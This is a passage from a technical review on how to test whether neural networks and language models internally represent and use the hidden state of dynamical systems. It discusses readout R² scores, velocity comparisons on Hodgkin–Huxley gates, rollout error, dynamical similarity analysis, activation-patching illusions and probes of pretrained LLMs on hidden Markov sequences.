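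They also warned that state R² can be high even when a model misses much of the state. A model that tracks only one of three state variables scores 1, because the true state explains everything the model represents. The untrained network on dSprites came close to this case. State R² is therefore useful only alongside a score that shows the model isn't missing anything important.

This work led to a shared set of tests. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2025) simulated recordings from networks trained on tasks such as remembering three bits or moving an arm, so the true dynamics were known. It scored models on reconstruction, on simplicity (whether the model adds features that the true system lacks), and on input accuracy. Input accuracy matters when a model must infer the signals that reach the neurons from outside, because it can attribute to those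 signals changes that the system's own dynamics produced.

The current version has five tasks. *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the true network stores a memory in the timing of an oscillation. As the fitted models got larger, rate R² rose from 0.68 to 0.77 while state R² fell from 0.97 to 0.92. Choosing a model by how well it reconstructed the rates would therefore have favored one with more invented activity. Even with a state R² of 0.92, the internal activity suggested the wrong memory mechanism, one based on firing rates instead of timing.

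State R² may also work less well for large models. A Princeton thesis, *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark extended to Neural ODE Models of Perceptual Decision-Making*, found that rate R² was robust across models in a decision task, but that state R² was reliable for low-dimensional models.

### What a low reverse R² leaves open

A low reverse R² shows that the chosen state does not dominate the activations, but the state may still be present and important. In the top row of the ten-direction example, the activations contain the state perfectly even though reverse R² is 0.06.

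A sequence predictor may need to hold information besides the state, such as the latest observation, its position in the sequence, or intermediate results for the next update. The tester's list of state variables may also be incomplete. Suppose two of the eight unrelated directions hold velocities that the tester left out. Adding those velocities to the list raises reverse R² from 2/34 to 10/34, or 0.29, without any change in the network.

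Kutluozen and colleagues accept this point and do not expect general-purpose networks to meet their strict definition of a linear match. They also note that a variable encoded faithfully along a curve scores low on reverse R². They worry that the activity a readout ignores may govern what the network does in unfamiliar conditions. They expect changes along the readout's directions to work less reliably in those conditions, but have not tested this.

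A low score is a more serious problem for neuroscientists, because they want to treat the model's entire internal activity as an account of the brain's dynamics. Someone monitoring a predictor's internal estimate of an aircraft's speed needs only a readout that stays accurate in the conditions where the aircraft will fly.

### Readouts from latent world models

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider applied readouts to three latent world models, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, which predict how their own activations will change after each action. The models learned to control a simulated pendulum, a pole on a cart and a two-jointed arm. The readouts were small neural networks, so a good score shows that the activations contain the state, but not necessarily in linear form.

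The researchers divided each readout's average error by that of a control fitted to shuffled labels, which can do little better than chance. For positions, the error was mostly between 0 and 7 per cent of the control's. For velocities, it was between 3 and 22 per cent, and models that learned from images had larger errors than models that received the state directly. If the errors and the states have similarly shaped distributions, even 22 per cent corresponds to an R² of about 0.95.

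A further test on the cart showed that the readout could not supply information missing from the models' input. When TD-MPC2 and LeWM received three successive images, the velocity error was 10 to 11 per cent of the control's. With only one image, which does not reveal velocity, the error rose to about 130 per cent, worse than guessing. When the researchers added the true velocities to the input, the error fell to 1 to 2 per cent.

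In the same study, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider built an artificial model of the cart whose internal state was the true state, then added noise to the rule that predicts the next state. Both linear and nonlinear readouts still had an R² of 1, but a controller that planned with the model did worse as the noise increased. A readout uses the internal state at one moment, so it can't detect errors in how the model predicts the next state.

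## Does the learned state change over time as the true state does?

A readout can closely match the true state at every sampled moment and still give the wrong rate of change. Suppose the true state is sin t and the readout returns sin t + 0.05 sin 20t. The readout's R² for the state is 0.9975. But the true rate of change is cos t, and the readout's is cos t + cos 20t. The error, cos 20t, has the same variance as the true rate, so R² for the rate of change is 0.

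A network that receives a new observation at every step can get the state's values right even if it has learned a poor rule for moving the state forward, because each observation corrects its state. The poor rule does little harm until the network has to run without observations.

### Comparing transition rules in linear systems

For a linear network, the tester checks whether PM = AP, where P is the fitted map, M is the network's transition matrix and A is the system's. Fitted matrices never satisfy this exactly, so the tester needs to measure the discrepancy. *Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) uses the size of PM − AP divided by the size of P.

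The tester also has to compare the network's update with the right matrix. A network that tracks the Kalman filter's estimate while reading measurements should follow the filter's rule, A − FC. It should follow A only when it runs on its own forecasts. In the earlier one-variable system, A − FC is 0.36 and A is 0.9, so a tester who compared the network's recurrent weight with 0.9 would reject a network that implements the filter perfectly.

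Comparing eigenvalues is easier because it needs no readout, but it is a weaker test because systems with the same eigenvalues can move differently. For example, the matrix with rows (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.5) and the matrix with rows (0.9, 4) and (0, 0.5) both have eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5. Starting from (0, 1), the first system moves to (0, 0.5) and the second to (4, 0.5). A change of coordinates can turn one matrix into the other, but once a readout has fixed the coordinates, only one of them can be right. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) gives a nonlinear example of two systems with identical eigenvalues and different patterns of motion. A method based on eigenvalues alone separated them poorly.

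The motion test also misses some errors. On the noiseless rotation, a readout that always reports where the point was ten steps ago satisfies PM = AP exactly, because the delayed point moves by the same rule as the real one. Chen, Vedovati and colleagues (2025) prove a general version for linear systems in *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment*. If a map H carries the first system's motion onto the second's, so does H multiplied by any invertible polynomial in the first system's matrix. When they trained a program to find such maps, it aligned the motion well even with 128 variables, but the maps it found were usually very different from the ones that had generated the data. A tester therefore needs to check the readout's values as well as its motion.

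### Carrying a nonlinear model's velocity through the readout

In a nonlinear system there may be no fixed matrices to compare, but the chain rule can still show whether the learned state changes as the true state does. Suppose a positive quantity x decays at the rate dx/dt = −x, and a hidden unit holds z = x². The unit then follows dz/dt = −2z, which looks like a different law. The readout x̂ = √z has slope 1/(2√z), and multiplying this by dz/dt gives dx̂/dt = −2z/(2√z) = −√z = −x̂, so the unit follows the correct law in other coordinates.

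For a readout r that takes activations z and a measured voltage V, the implied velocity is:

dx̂/dt = (∂r/∂z) dz/dt + (∂r/∂V) dV/dt

*Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (Zang, Hao and Cai, 2026) calls this the transported field. The tester compares it with the true law's velocity at the same moments.

The comparison has to include speed as well as direction. By default, Chen and colleagues' method scores only the angle between the two velocities. This helps find systems that trace the same paths, but the method would also give a perfect score to a model of a falling object in which everything happened at half speed.

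### A nerve cell with three hidden gates

In the late 1940s, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley could measure current and voltage across the membrane of a squid's giant nerve fiber, but they could not observe what controlled the current. They proposed three variables, now called gates, with values between 0 and 1. The potassium current is proportional to n⁴ and the sodium current to m³h. At a voltage V, each gate x moves toward an equilibrium x∞(V) with a time constant τ(V):

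dx/dt = (x∞(V) − x) / τ(V)

Zang and colleagues simulated these equations and trained models on current and voltage alone. They withheld the gates until they had trained and chosen the models. They then tested whether each model could forecast the cell's response, whether a readout could recover the gates, whether the same readout worked under new experimental protocols, and whether the transported field agreed with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations.

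The data consisted of 2,600 trajectories from eight protocols. Some were current-clamp protocols, in which the experimenter sets the current and records the voltage, and the rest were voltage-clamp protocols, which do the reverse. Each model received 15 milliseconds of history and forecast the next 20 without seeing any further responses.

The main model compressed the history into a few latent variables, each relaxing toward a voltage-dependent equilibrium. The model was not given the number of gates, their speeds or how they combined to produce current. But it already had much of the right form, which should have made the gates easier to find than in an ordinary sequence predictor.

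The table shows averages over five training runs with different random seeds. Forecast error is relative to the standard deviation of the responses, and the last two columns show R² for gate m under voltage clamp.

| Latent variables | Forecast error | Spread across seeds | Gate R², new protocols | Value of m | Rate of change of m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.091 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 0.552 | 0.039 | – | – | – |
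| 3 | 0.455 | 0.0004 | 0.38 | 0.992 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.443 | 0.007 | 0.60 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.404 | 0.033 | 0.81 | 0.994 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.395 | 0.032 | 0.84 | 0.994 | 0.11 |

Both the error and its spread fell sharply at three latent variables, the true number of gates. This drop is suggestive, but beyond three the error kept falling and the spread rose again. The forecasts were also far from perfect. With three latent variables, the error was 0.154 under voltage clamp but 0.755 under current clamp, and the model predicted the exact number of voltage spikes in only 32 per cent of test windows.

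### How much of the gate reading came from voltage

On familiar protocols, the readout recovered the gates from three latent variables with an average R² of 0.995. This doesn't show that the model had found three gates, because in one matched comparison a model with a single latent variable scored 0.937. The readout also received the voltage, and the gates vary together on familiar protocols, so the voltage and one latent variable were enough to estimate all three. On new protocols those correlations changed, and the score with three latent variables fell to 0.38.

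Gate m is especially easy to predict from voltage because it is fast and rarely far from its equilibrium. Under voltage clamp, the voltage alone predicted m with an R² of 0.976. Adding the latent variables raised the R² to between 0.992 and 0.994, which removed at least two thirds of the remaining error, so these variables contained information about m beyond that in the voltage.

Under current clamp with three latent variables, R² for m was 0.89 when the readout received the measured voltage, 0.41 when it received the model's own forecast of the voltage, and 0.05 when it received no voltage. A monitor that had to rely on the model's forecasts would therefore have done much worse than one with access to the measured voltage.

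### Right values, wrong motion

With three latent variables, the transported field had an R² of only 0.27 for m at the same voltage-clamp moments where the readout recovered m almost perfectly. The R² was higher for the slower gates, at 0.90 for n and 0.74 for h. Adding more latent variables did not reliably improve the result for m.

Zang and colleagues checked whether the test itself was at fault by replacing the model with the exact gates, mixed by a known invertible transformation, and fitting the same kind of readout. They also tested three other architectures: S4D, a state-space sequence model; the GRU, a gated recurrent network; and the latent ODE, which learns a continuous law of motion.

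| Source of the latent variables | Value of m | Rate of n | Rate of m | Rate of h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model, 3 variables | 0.992 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| S4D, 5 variables | 0.993 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| GRU, 5 variables | 0.991 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| Latent ODE, 2 variables | 0.983 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| True gates, linear mixing | 1.000 | 0.97 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| True gates, nonlinear mixing | 1.000 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

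The test clearly detects correct motion of m, so the models' low scores for that gate are evidence of a fault. It is less reliable for the slow gates, n and h. Even the true gates scored only 0.75 for n after nonlinear mixing, so the main model's 0.74 for h is weak evidence of a fault.

S4D made the best forecasts and had the best score for the motion of m. On new protocols, that score fell from 0.41 to 0.20, although S4D's readout of m still had an R² of 0.97.

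### Why a small error in value becomes a large error in motion

The Hodgkin–Huxley law makes it possible to split the error in the motion exactly. Let f(x) be the true velocity at the true gate value x, and f(x̂) the velocity that the same law gives at the decoded value x̂. Then:

dx̂/dt − f(x) = [dx̂/dt − f(x̂)] − (x̂ − x) / τ(V)

The bracket is the difference between the decoded value's rate of change and the rate the law gives at that value. The last term is the error in the decoded value divided by the time constant. An error of 0.02 in a gate adds 0.004 per millisecond to the velocity error if the time constant is 5 milliseconds, and 0.4 per millisecond if it is 0.05 milliseconds.

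In a separate analysis of the models with three latent variables, the total velocity error for m was 0.71 of the true velocity's typical size. The value error divided by τ was 0.68 and the bracketed term was 0.21, so most of the velocity error came from small errors in the decoded value. In other fits, the two terms partly canceled or reinforced each other, and readouts with nearly identical scores for m's value had very different velocity errors.

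This could mean that the models had learned the right law and the readout only decoded the gate imprecisely. Zang and colleagues checked by starting the model and the true law from the same decoded value and comparing how each changed over the next 0.1 milliseconds. This removes the error in the decoded value from the comparison. For m, the R² between the two changes was still only 0.14 for the main model and 0.34 for S4D. Scoring the next value instead of the change would have given every model an R² of at least 0.998, because a gate barely moves in so short a time.

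Two further results suggest that the decoded m was not behaving like a gate. In the true equations, the velocity of m depends only on m and the voltage. In the models, adding the other latent information improved predictions of the decoded velocity by 0.15 to 0.16 in R², compared with at most 0.024 for the disguised true gates when the baseline was well estimated. The decoded m also jumped by a median of 0.21 to 0.25 when the experimenter changed the voltage, as a readout that relies heavily on voltage will. A physical gate can't jump, and the true gate moved by about 0.03 in one time step.

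Learning how m changes may have improved the models' forecasts very little. If a gate is almost always near the equilibrium set by the voltage, assuming it is always there makes forecasts only slightly worse. The true velocity was close to zero at most of the sampled moments, so the score depends mainly on the short periods after a voltage change. The models' velocity for m was almost uncorrelated with the true velocity where the time constant was below 0.16 milliseconds. Where the time constant was longer, the correlation was about 0.75, but the models still understated the velocity by more than half.

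Fitting the readout to the motion as well as the values still left a large velocity error. In four models, this reduced the error to between 0.93 and 0.97 of the true velocity's size and lowered gate R² by 0.04 to 0.08. Retraining on data with twice the time resolution did not remove the error either. A different readout might still do so, since the study covers only particular models and fitted maps, all on simulated cells with fixed parameters.

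Changing the protocol can also reveal errors in a model's dynamics that reading out the gates misses. Zang and colleagues trained two versions of an equation-discovery model, one with the experimenter's commands as input and one without. On new protocols, readouts recovered the gates about equally well from both versions, with R² near 0.74. But under voltage clamp, R² for the velocity of the model's own latent variables was 0.63 with the commands and −0.12 without them.

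### One-step error and rollout error

A rollout tests the transition rule more directly, because errors can accumulate. But the forecast error grows even when the rule is perfect. Wang and colleagues trained a one-step predictor on a system that keeps 0.9 of its value at each step and receives noise of variance 1. The predictor learned a coefficient of 0.9001. Its mean squared error was 0.998 one step ahead and 5.10 sixteen steps ahead, and the true coefficient gave the same errors.

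All of this growth comes from unpredictable noise. Each step adds new noise of variance 1 and carries over 0.81 of the previous step's error variance, so after K steps the error variance is the sum of the first K terms of 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …. The sum approaches 5.26, which is also the long-run variance of the state, so almost nothing about the state can be predicted sixteen steps ahead. Training the predictor on eight-step rollouts did not lower the error. A tester who supplied the true state at every step would not see the growth, because each forecast would be only one step ahead.

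The hidden rotation adds a different source of error. Wang and colleagues trained two networks on one-step forecasts, giving one only the current observation and the other the last eight. The point's motion and the measurements both had noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The final column gives the error that would remain if the forecaster knew the point's exact position and rule.

| Steps ahead | Current observation | Last eight observations | Noise alone |
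|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.165 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.572 | 0.015 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 1.670 | 0.024 | 0.013 |
| 8 | 2.268 | 0.030 | 0.023 |
| 16 | 0.778 | 0.056 | 0.043 |

Noise adds 0.0025 to the variance of the observed coordinate at each step, and the final measurement adds another 0.0025, which gives 0.0425 after sixteen steps. This unavoidable noise accounts for about three quarters of the eight-observation network's error at that horizon. The rest comes from imperfect knowledge of the current position and imperfect training. For the network given only the current observation, about 95 per cent of the error is avoidable and arises because one observation doesn't reveal the hidden coordinate.

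That network seems to improve between eight and sixteen steps, but only because a full turn takes 15.7 steps. After sixteen steps the point is almost back where it started, so even a poor forecast lands near it. Testing only at sixteen steps would therefore underestimate the fault. Training the eight-observation network on eight-step rollouts reduced its sixteen-step error only from 0.056 to 0.053, so giving the network enough history mattered far more than training it on longer forecasts.

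In nonlinear systems, rolling out a perfect one-step forecast can also introduce a bias. Wang and colleagues give the example of a state whose next value is its square plus noise with mean 0 and variance 1. From 0, the best forecast of the next value is 0, and feeding that back in gives 0 again. But the true average two steps ahead is 1, because the value after one step is just the noise, and its square averages 1. Adding random noise at each step and averaging many rollouts removes the bias, provided the model has the right noise distribution. A rollout can therefore be biased even when the state and the one-step rule are right.

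A good arrangement of the activations also doesn't guarantee that they change over time as the true state does. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues added a penalty similar to LeJEPA's, which pushes the activations toward equal variance in all directions. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 10 left the eight-step error between 0.78 and 0.85 in all three training runs. The penalty depends only on where the activations lie, so it can influence the transition rule only by changing the encoder.

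### Comparing motion without shared coordinates

Checking PM = AP or the transported field requires a map between activations and the true state. In 2023, Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, in *Beyond Geometry*, proposed dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which tries to compare the motion of two systems without one. For each system, DSA stacks recent recordings into a long vector, reduces it to its main components, and fits a matrix that predicts the next vector from the current one. With enough components, such a matrix can approximate nonlinear motion. The distance between two systems with matrices A₁ and A₂ is then the smallest value of:

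‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖

over all orthogonal matrices C, so DSA allows only similarity transformations that don't stretch the coordinates.

Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 recurrent networks to remember three bits. The shapes traced by the activations differed by architecture, but when they compared the dynamics using dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), they found almost no difference, which agrees with an earlier analysis of this task. They also simulated three decision-making systems with the same average paths but different dynamics. DSA separated these almost perfectly, while comparing their shapes could not.

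Later work shows that a DSA distance is hard to interpret. Godara and colleagues prove that an orthogonal match is neither necessary nor sufficient for two systems to be the same up to a relabeling of states. The rotation shows why it isn't necessary. The squared entries of its transition matrix sum to 2 in the original coordinates and to about 5.4 when the state is a pair of successive observations. Orthogonal changes of coordinates preserve this sum, so none can align the two matrices, even though they describe the same system. DSA's preprocessing gives all retained components equal variance. This removes linear distortions like this one if no components are lost, but it may not remove nonlinear ones. In one test, Godara and colleagues smoothly stretched and squeezed a simple system's coordinates, and the scaled DSA distance between the original and distorted versions rose from 0 to 0.5–0.8.

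Their alternative, conjugacy-based similarity analysis, allows only changes of coordinates that come from relabeling the states. The distance it measured stayed below about 0.08 in the same test. But the researchers had given it a family of relabelings that included the right one, and a tester would not normally have such a family.

Chen and colleagues found another weakness in comparisons based on linear approximations. Two nonlinear networks could match closely near one resting point even though their other resting points were in quite different places. *InputDSA* points out that the original method also ignores inputs, so it may classify two similar systems as different if they received different inputs.

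When a simulator provides the true state, a fitted readout gives a candidate relabeling. The tester can check that specific map with PM = AP or the transported field, which is more informative than checking whether some rotation makes two matrices look alike.

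## Does the network use the state that can be read from it?

A network can hold a readable copy of the hidden state and still base its forecasts on something else. To test whether it uses the copy, researchers edit the activations to represent a different state and check whether the forecasts change as the true system's behavior would. These edits often shift the forecasts in the intended direction. But an edit can do this even if the network doesn't normally use the copy, and a change in the next forecast alone doesn't show that the network tracks a state over time.

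### Editing the state

A linear readout estimates the state from the activations h as ŝ = Wh + b. To make it return a different state s′, the researcher adds the smallest sufficient change to the activations:

Δh = W⁺(s′ − ŝ)

W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W. For a single state variable with weights w, W⁺ is w divided by the squared length of w. The network then continues from the edited activations.

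In the earlier system with states A and B, the belief that A will emit the next letter is 0.74 after one "a", and the forecast of another "a" is 0.644. After one "b", the belief is 0.26 and the forecast of "a" is 0.356. If we change the network's belief from 0.74 to 0.26 after one "a", its forecast should fall to 0.356. If the next letter is then "a", the following forecast should be 0.540, as it is after "b, a". An edit that only overwrote the first forecast would also produce 0.356, but the following forecast would be 0.701, as it is after "a, a".

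A transformer may fail the second check even if it uses a belief state, because it can look up the original letter and recompute the belief, so the researcher may have to edit several positions at once. In a recurrent network, the edit should persist because the activations are the network's only record of the past.

In another method, activation patching, the researcher runs the network on two histories and copies some or all of the activations from one run into the other. A whole copied vector is one that the network does reach by itself, but copying only some directions can produce a combination that never occurs naturally.

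Either kind of edit needs controls. One control is a change of the same size in a random direction, which tests whether any disturbance would have had the same effect. An edit can easily pass this control in a large network. With 2,048 activations, a random direction has on average only 1/2,048 of its squared length along any given direction, so it barely changes the activations along the few directions in which they vary most. A random direction chosen from those few is a fairer comparison.

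Other edits should leave every later forecast unchanged, such as swapping the activations from two histories that lead to the same belief. If the forecasts do change, they depend on details of the past that the belief state leaves out. Editing a state variable that never affects the observations, such as the position of a cart whose only sensor is a speedometer, is a similar control.

### When an edit works through the wrong pathway

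An edit can produce exactly the right forecast without changing the variable that the network normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example with three hidden units. The network receives a number x, sets its units to (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. The output is always x, and it comes from the third unit. The first unit also holds x but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is always zero.

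Suppose the input is 1 and we copy activations from a run with input 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The edit produces this output by carrying the difference between the two runs from the first unit into the second, which is normally inactive, so the result wrongly suggests that the edit has found where the network stores x.

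Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. In their task, two people go to a store, one gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The model uses a signal for which name came first. The researchers searched one layer's hidden units for a direction that would reverse this signal when the activation along it was swapped between sentences. They measured, in log odds, how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed.

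| What the researchers swapped | Share of the preference removed |
|---|---|
| The whole layer | −8% |
| The direction found by the search | 47% |
| Only the part of that direction that can affect the layer's output | 14% |
| Only the part that cannot | 0% |

Swapping the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference, so the layer does not normally carry the signal. The direction worked mainly because it combined a part that differed between sentences with a part that could change the output. Many such combinations are possible in a layer like this, since at least 2,304 of its 3,072 dimensions have no effect on its output. In the residual stream, which does carry the signal, swapping the whole vector removed 124 per cent of the preference and swapping the best single direction removed 141 per cent.

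Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how the researchers trained and evaluated their edits. The three-unit network gives the objection some support because, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, rotating its coordinates makes the supposedly illusory direction the one that carries x. The objection is weaker for GPT-2, where the same rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

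A tester can look for this problem by swapping the whole layer and by removing the part of the edit that later weights ignore. A readout fitted to the true state is probably less prone to it than a direction chosen for its effect on the output, because the fitting doesn't select for that effect.

### When a flexible map can match anything

The tests so far use linear readouts, but the activations might encode a nonlinear system's state nonlinearly. One could test for this by using an invertible map to convert activations to state coordinates, editing the state there, and converting the result back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with no limit on the map, almost any network passes this test for almost any algorithm.

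They assume that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs produce different activations, and that each layer has some activations that lead to each possible output. They also assume that the algorithm's steps fit into the order of the network's layers and that the network solves the task. The map can then work like a lookup table that gives each activation vector a code, one part of which is the algorithm's variable. When an edit creates a new combination of codes, the inverse map can send it to activations that produce the output the algorithm requires.

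In the experiments, training found such maps. One task was to decide whether two pairs of inputs are either both equal or both unequal. With a flexible enough map, edits to an untrained network produced the algorithm's yes-or-no answer more than 80 per cent of the time. Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models on naming the recipient. Edits through a flexible map worked perfectly in untrained models. Flexible maps could also align the algorithm with the 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which never learn the task.

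A match between activations and hidden states "up to an invertible map" is almost no evidence if the tester can choose the map freely. If a network's activations preserve every detail of the history, the tester can compute any function of that history from them, including the belief state of a completely different system. The theorems on nonlinear systems are not affected in the same way. Klindt and colleagues, for instance, derive the map from the training objective instead of searching for one that works.

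A linear map is enough when the system is linear, because the system's state is defined only up to a linear change of coordinates. For a nonlinear system, allowing only linear maps could lead us to reject a network that uses the right state after a nonlinear change of coordinates. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be.

Testing the map on new cases helps. When a map fitted on one set of names was tested on another, the edits mostly failed. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear maps were also more informative than the most flexible map, which worked at every stage of training. Linear maps worked nearly perfectly only in the fully trained model, and their success followed the model's own progress on the task. However, edits through a linear map sometimes gave the right answer more often than the unedited model did, so even a linear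 map may add something the network lacks.

Researchers testing for hidden states can also use both checks. They can fit the map on some histories and make the edits on others, and they can repeat the whole procedure on an untrained network.

### Language models on hidden Markov data

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) combined readouts and edits to study how existing language models forecast a hidden Markov model's output. They tested 12 models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on sequences of up to 4,096 symbols. The models received no further training, so each had to infer the system's rules and current state from the sequence alone. The sequences came from 75 systems, each with four hidden states and two, four or eight possible symbols. The systems also differed in how random their transitions were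 and how noisy their symbols were.

The models' forecasts generally approached those of an ideal observer who knew the rules, most consistently for the Qwen models. The OLMo models got worse on long sequences. When the system produced one symbol over and over, most models failed to continue the repetition, perhaps because they were trained on ordinary text.

The researchers then compared the language models' forecasts with those of standard algorithms. Baum–Welch, which repeatedly re-estimates the system's probabilities, forecast well from very short sequences, but the language models did not. The researchers therefore ruled it out, which left three kinds of algorithm.

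| Candidate | What it uses | How it forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear n-gram | The last n symbols | Adds a separate contribution from each symbol |
| Nonlinear n-gram | The last n symbols | Learns a separate forecast for each combination of symbols |
| Spectral | The whole sequence | Updates a short vector after each symbol, with rules estimated from the frequencies of single symbols, pairs and triples |

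The spectral method is the only one of the three that carries a state forward. Its vector is a belief expressed in different coordinates, like the state of a generalized hidden Markov model. Dai and colleagues prove that a transformer could implement any of the three methods. None of the methods matched the language models on every system.

### A small transformer with a short window

Dai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a single system with three states and three symbols to see which method it learns when the rules never change. One layer with one attention head was enough. The head attended mostly to about the last six symbols.

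They also derived the weights that the output layer would have if the network predicted from a fixed window of recent symbols. The difference between these weights and the learned ones shrank as they lengthened the window, then levelled off at a window of about six symbols. With a window of eight, the two sets of weights were almost identical.

The network seems to build its forecast in two steps. After attention, the activations encoded each recent symbol separately, as the linear n-gram method does. The final forecasts matched those of the nonlinear method almost perfectly, so the multilayer perceptron must have combined the symbols. This agrees with Piotrowski and colleagues' finding that attention adds up separate pieces of evidence and the perceptron then corrects the total. It also means a transformer can show the shape of the exact beliefs while using only recent symbols.

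Attention reached further back when the symbols were noisier, as expected, but also when the transitions were more random, which is harder to explain. Dai and colleagues attribute the second effect to slower mixing, which keeps old states relevant for longer. But in their main experiments, mixing was faster when transitions were more random.

### Reading and editing a pretrained model

For the language models, Dai and colleagues developed the Principal Activations Probe and applied it mainly to Qwen-3-1.7B, which has 28 layers and 2,048 activations in its residual stream. The procedure has these steps:

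1. Run the model on 4,096 sequences from one system and record the residual stream at every layer.
2. Calculate what each candidate algorithm would hold at the same moment, as well as the exact belief.
3. Find the few directions in which each layer's activations vary most, usually eight for the edits.
4. Fit a ridge readout from those directions to the algorithm's quantity on 80 per cent of the sequences, and score it on the rest.
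5. Take pairs of histories for which the algorithm's most probable value differs, and edit one run so that it matches the other.
6. Check whether the model's most likely next symbol is now the one that the second history implies.

The original readout of the Mess3 transformer relied on directions that barely vary, and restricting the readout to strong directions prevents this. The broadest of the three versions of the edit replaces the whole activation vector, a narrower one replaces only the components along the strong directions, and the narrowest makes the smallest change that gives the readout its new value.

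On a system with three states, a readout from 243 directions recovered the exact belief almost perfectly from the second layer onward, and the recovered points formed a noisy version of the expected fractal. The editing experiments mainly used two systems with four states and four symbols. In the slow system, the state changes slowly and the symbols are noisy, so a good forecast has to combine many observations. In the fast system, the latest symbol nearly reveals the state. All three kinds of edit could steer the forecasts in both systems.

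In the slow system's first three layers, however, the belief was readable but edits failed, even when they replaced the whole vector. Dai and colleagues conclude that later computation bypasses this early information. But the edit changed only one position, so later layers could still rebuild the belief from the unedited positions before it. The failure therefore shows only that the forecast did not require the edited copy of the belief.

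Edits to earlier positions support this reading. Replacing only the position before the current one hardly changed the forecast. When the symbols were noisy, replacing the four to six positions before the current one often transferred the other history's forecast, especially in later layers.

The bigram forecast, which depends only on the latest symbol, shows the gap between reading and use more clearly. It was easy to read in both systems, but editing it had almost no effect in the slow system. In the fast system, editing it worked nearly as well as editing the exact belief. The model therefore relied on a richer summary of the sequence when the latest symbol was not enough.

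A belief could also be read from OLMo-2-1B, but no edit worked, not even replacing the whole vector with the one from the other history. In the last layer, that replacement reproduces the model's ordinary forecast for the other history. If it fails there, the ordinary forecasts must be poor, so the problem is in how the model turns the information into a forecast.

### Can a finite window be told apart from a belief state?

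Among the quantities the algorithms compute, the one from the n-gram methods gave the most effective edits in both systems. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models approximate a forecast from a finite window and do not carry out the best possible step-by-step inference. A window limits which observations can affect the forecast, but a model can still summarize those observations in a belief state. Sattar and colleagues' linear network received only the last ten inputs and outputs, yet its four hidden units held the filter estimate almost exactly.

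A test can distinguish the two only when older observations still improve the forecast. On the noiseless rotation, the last two observations determine the state, so earlier ones cannot improve the forecast. In the system with states A and B, earlier letters do help, but the older a letter is, the less it helps. The table shows forecasts after a long run of "b" followed by alternating letters, starting with "a" and ending with "b".

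| Letters since the run | Exact forecast of "a" | Best forecast from those letters alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.328 | 0.460 |
| 4 | 0.361 | 0.438 |
| 6 | 0.382 | 0.426 |
| 12 | 0.405 | 0.414 |

A six-letter window is off by about 0.045 here, and a twelve-letter window by less than 0.01. Histories like these are also rare, so the average difference over ordinary sequences would be even smaller.

In some systems, no fixed window of recent symbols is long enough to always show the state. Suppose a system repeatedly emits either a single 0 or a pair of 1s, with equal probability. After an odd number of 1s, another 1 is certain, so an observer has to remember whether the current run of 1s is odd or even. A window filled with 1s doesn't show which, but with a window of 20 symbols this happens only about once in a thousand steps. A network trained on this system could therefore predict almost as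 well without learning to keep track.

A good test therefore uses pairs of histories with the same last n symbols and different earlier ones, chosen so that the exact beliefs differ. A predictor limited to those n symbols must give the same forecast after both. This test needs no access to the activations. If the forecasts differ, the researcher can swap the activations between the two histories and check whether the forecasts swap too.

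Dai and colleagues' edits are less decisive. Their target for the n-gram methods is the algorithm's forecast, so a successful edit may only have overwritten a forecast the network had already computed. This is especially likely in late layers, where the activations already resemble output probabilities. Also, with four states and four symbols, the next-symbol forecast generally determines the belief, so changing one changes the other.

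Systems with two symbols would better separate the belief from the next-symbol forecast, because the forecast then has only one independent number, while a belief about four states has three. The researchers made edits in such systems too, but they scored only the prediction of the next symbol. An edit that changes the belief without changing that prediction should affect forecasts one or more steps later.

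Comparing forecasts gives some independent support for the idea that the language model uses a window. In the slow system, its forecasts came close to the linear n-gram's after 64 symbols, while the bigram and spectral forecasts remained further from the language model's even after 4,096. In the fast system, all the forecasts approached the ideal one, so agreement there is only weak evidence of which method the model uses.

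### A readable state can still be hard to plan with

A planner or controller can also use a network's internal state, but a good readout is not enough for that either. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studied variants of the latent world model LeWM. The planner encodes an image of the goal, tries out many action sequences in the model, and favors those whose predicted final activations are closest to the goal's.

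A linear readout does not measure the distances that this planner relies on. Suppose one unit holds ten times a block's angle and another holds a tenth of its position. A readout recovers both exactly, but the planner's distances will depend almost entirely on the angle. Recovery up to a rotation would avoid this problem, but recovery up to any other linear map might not.

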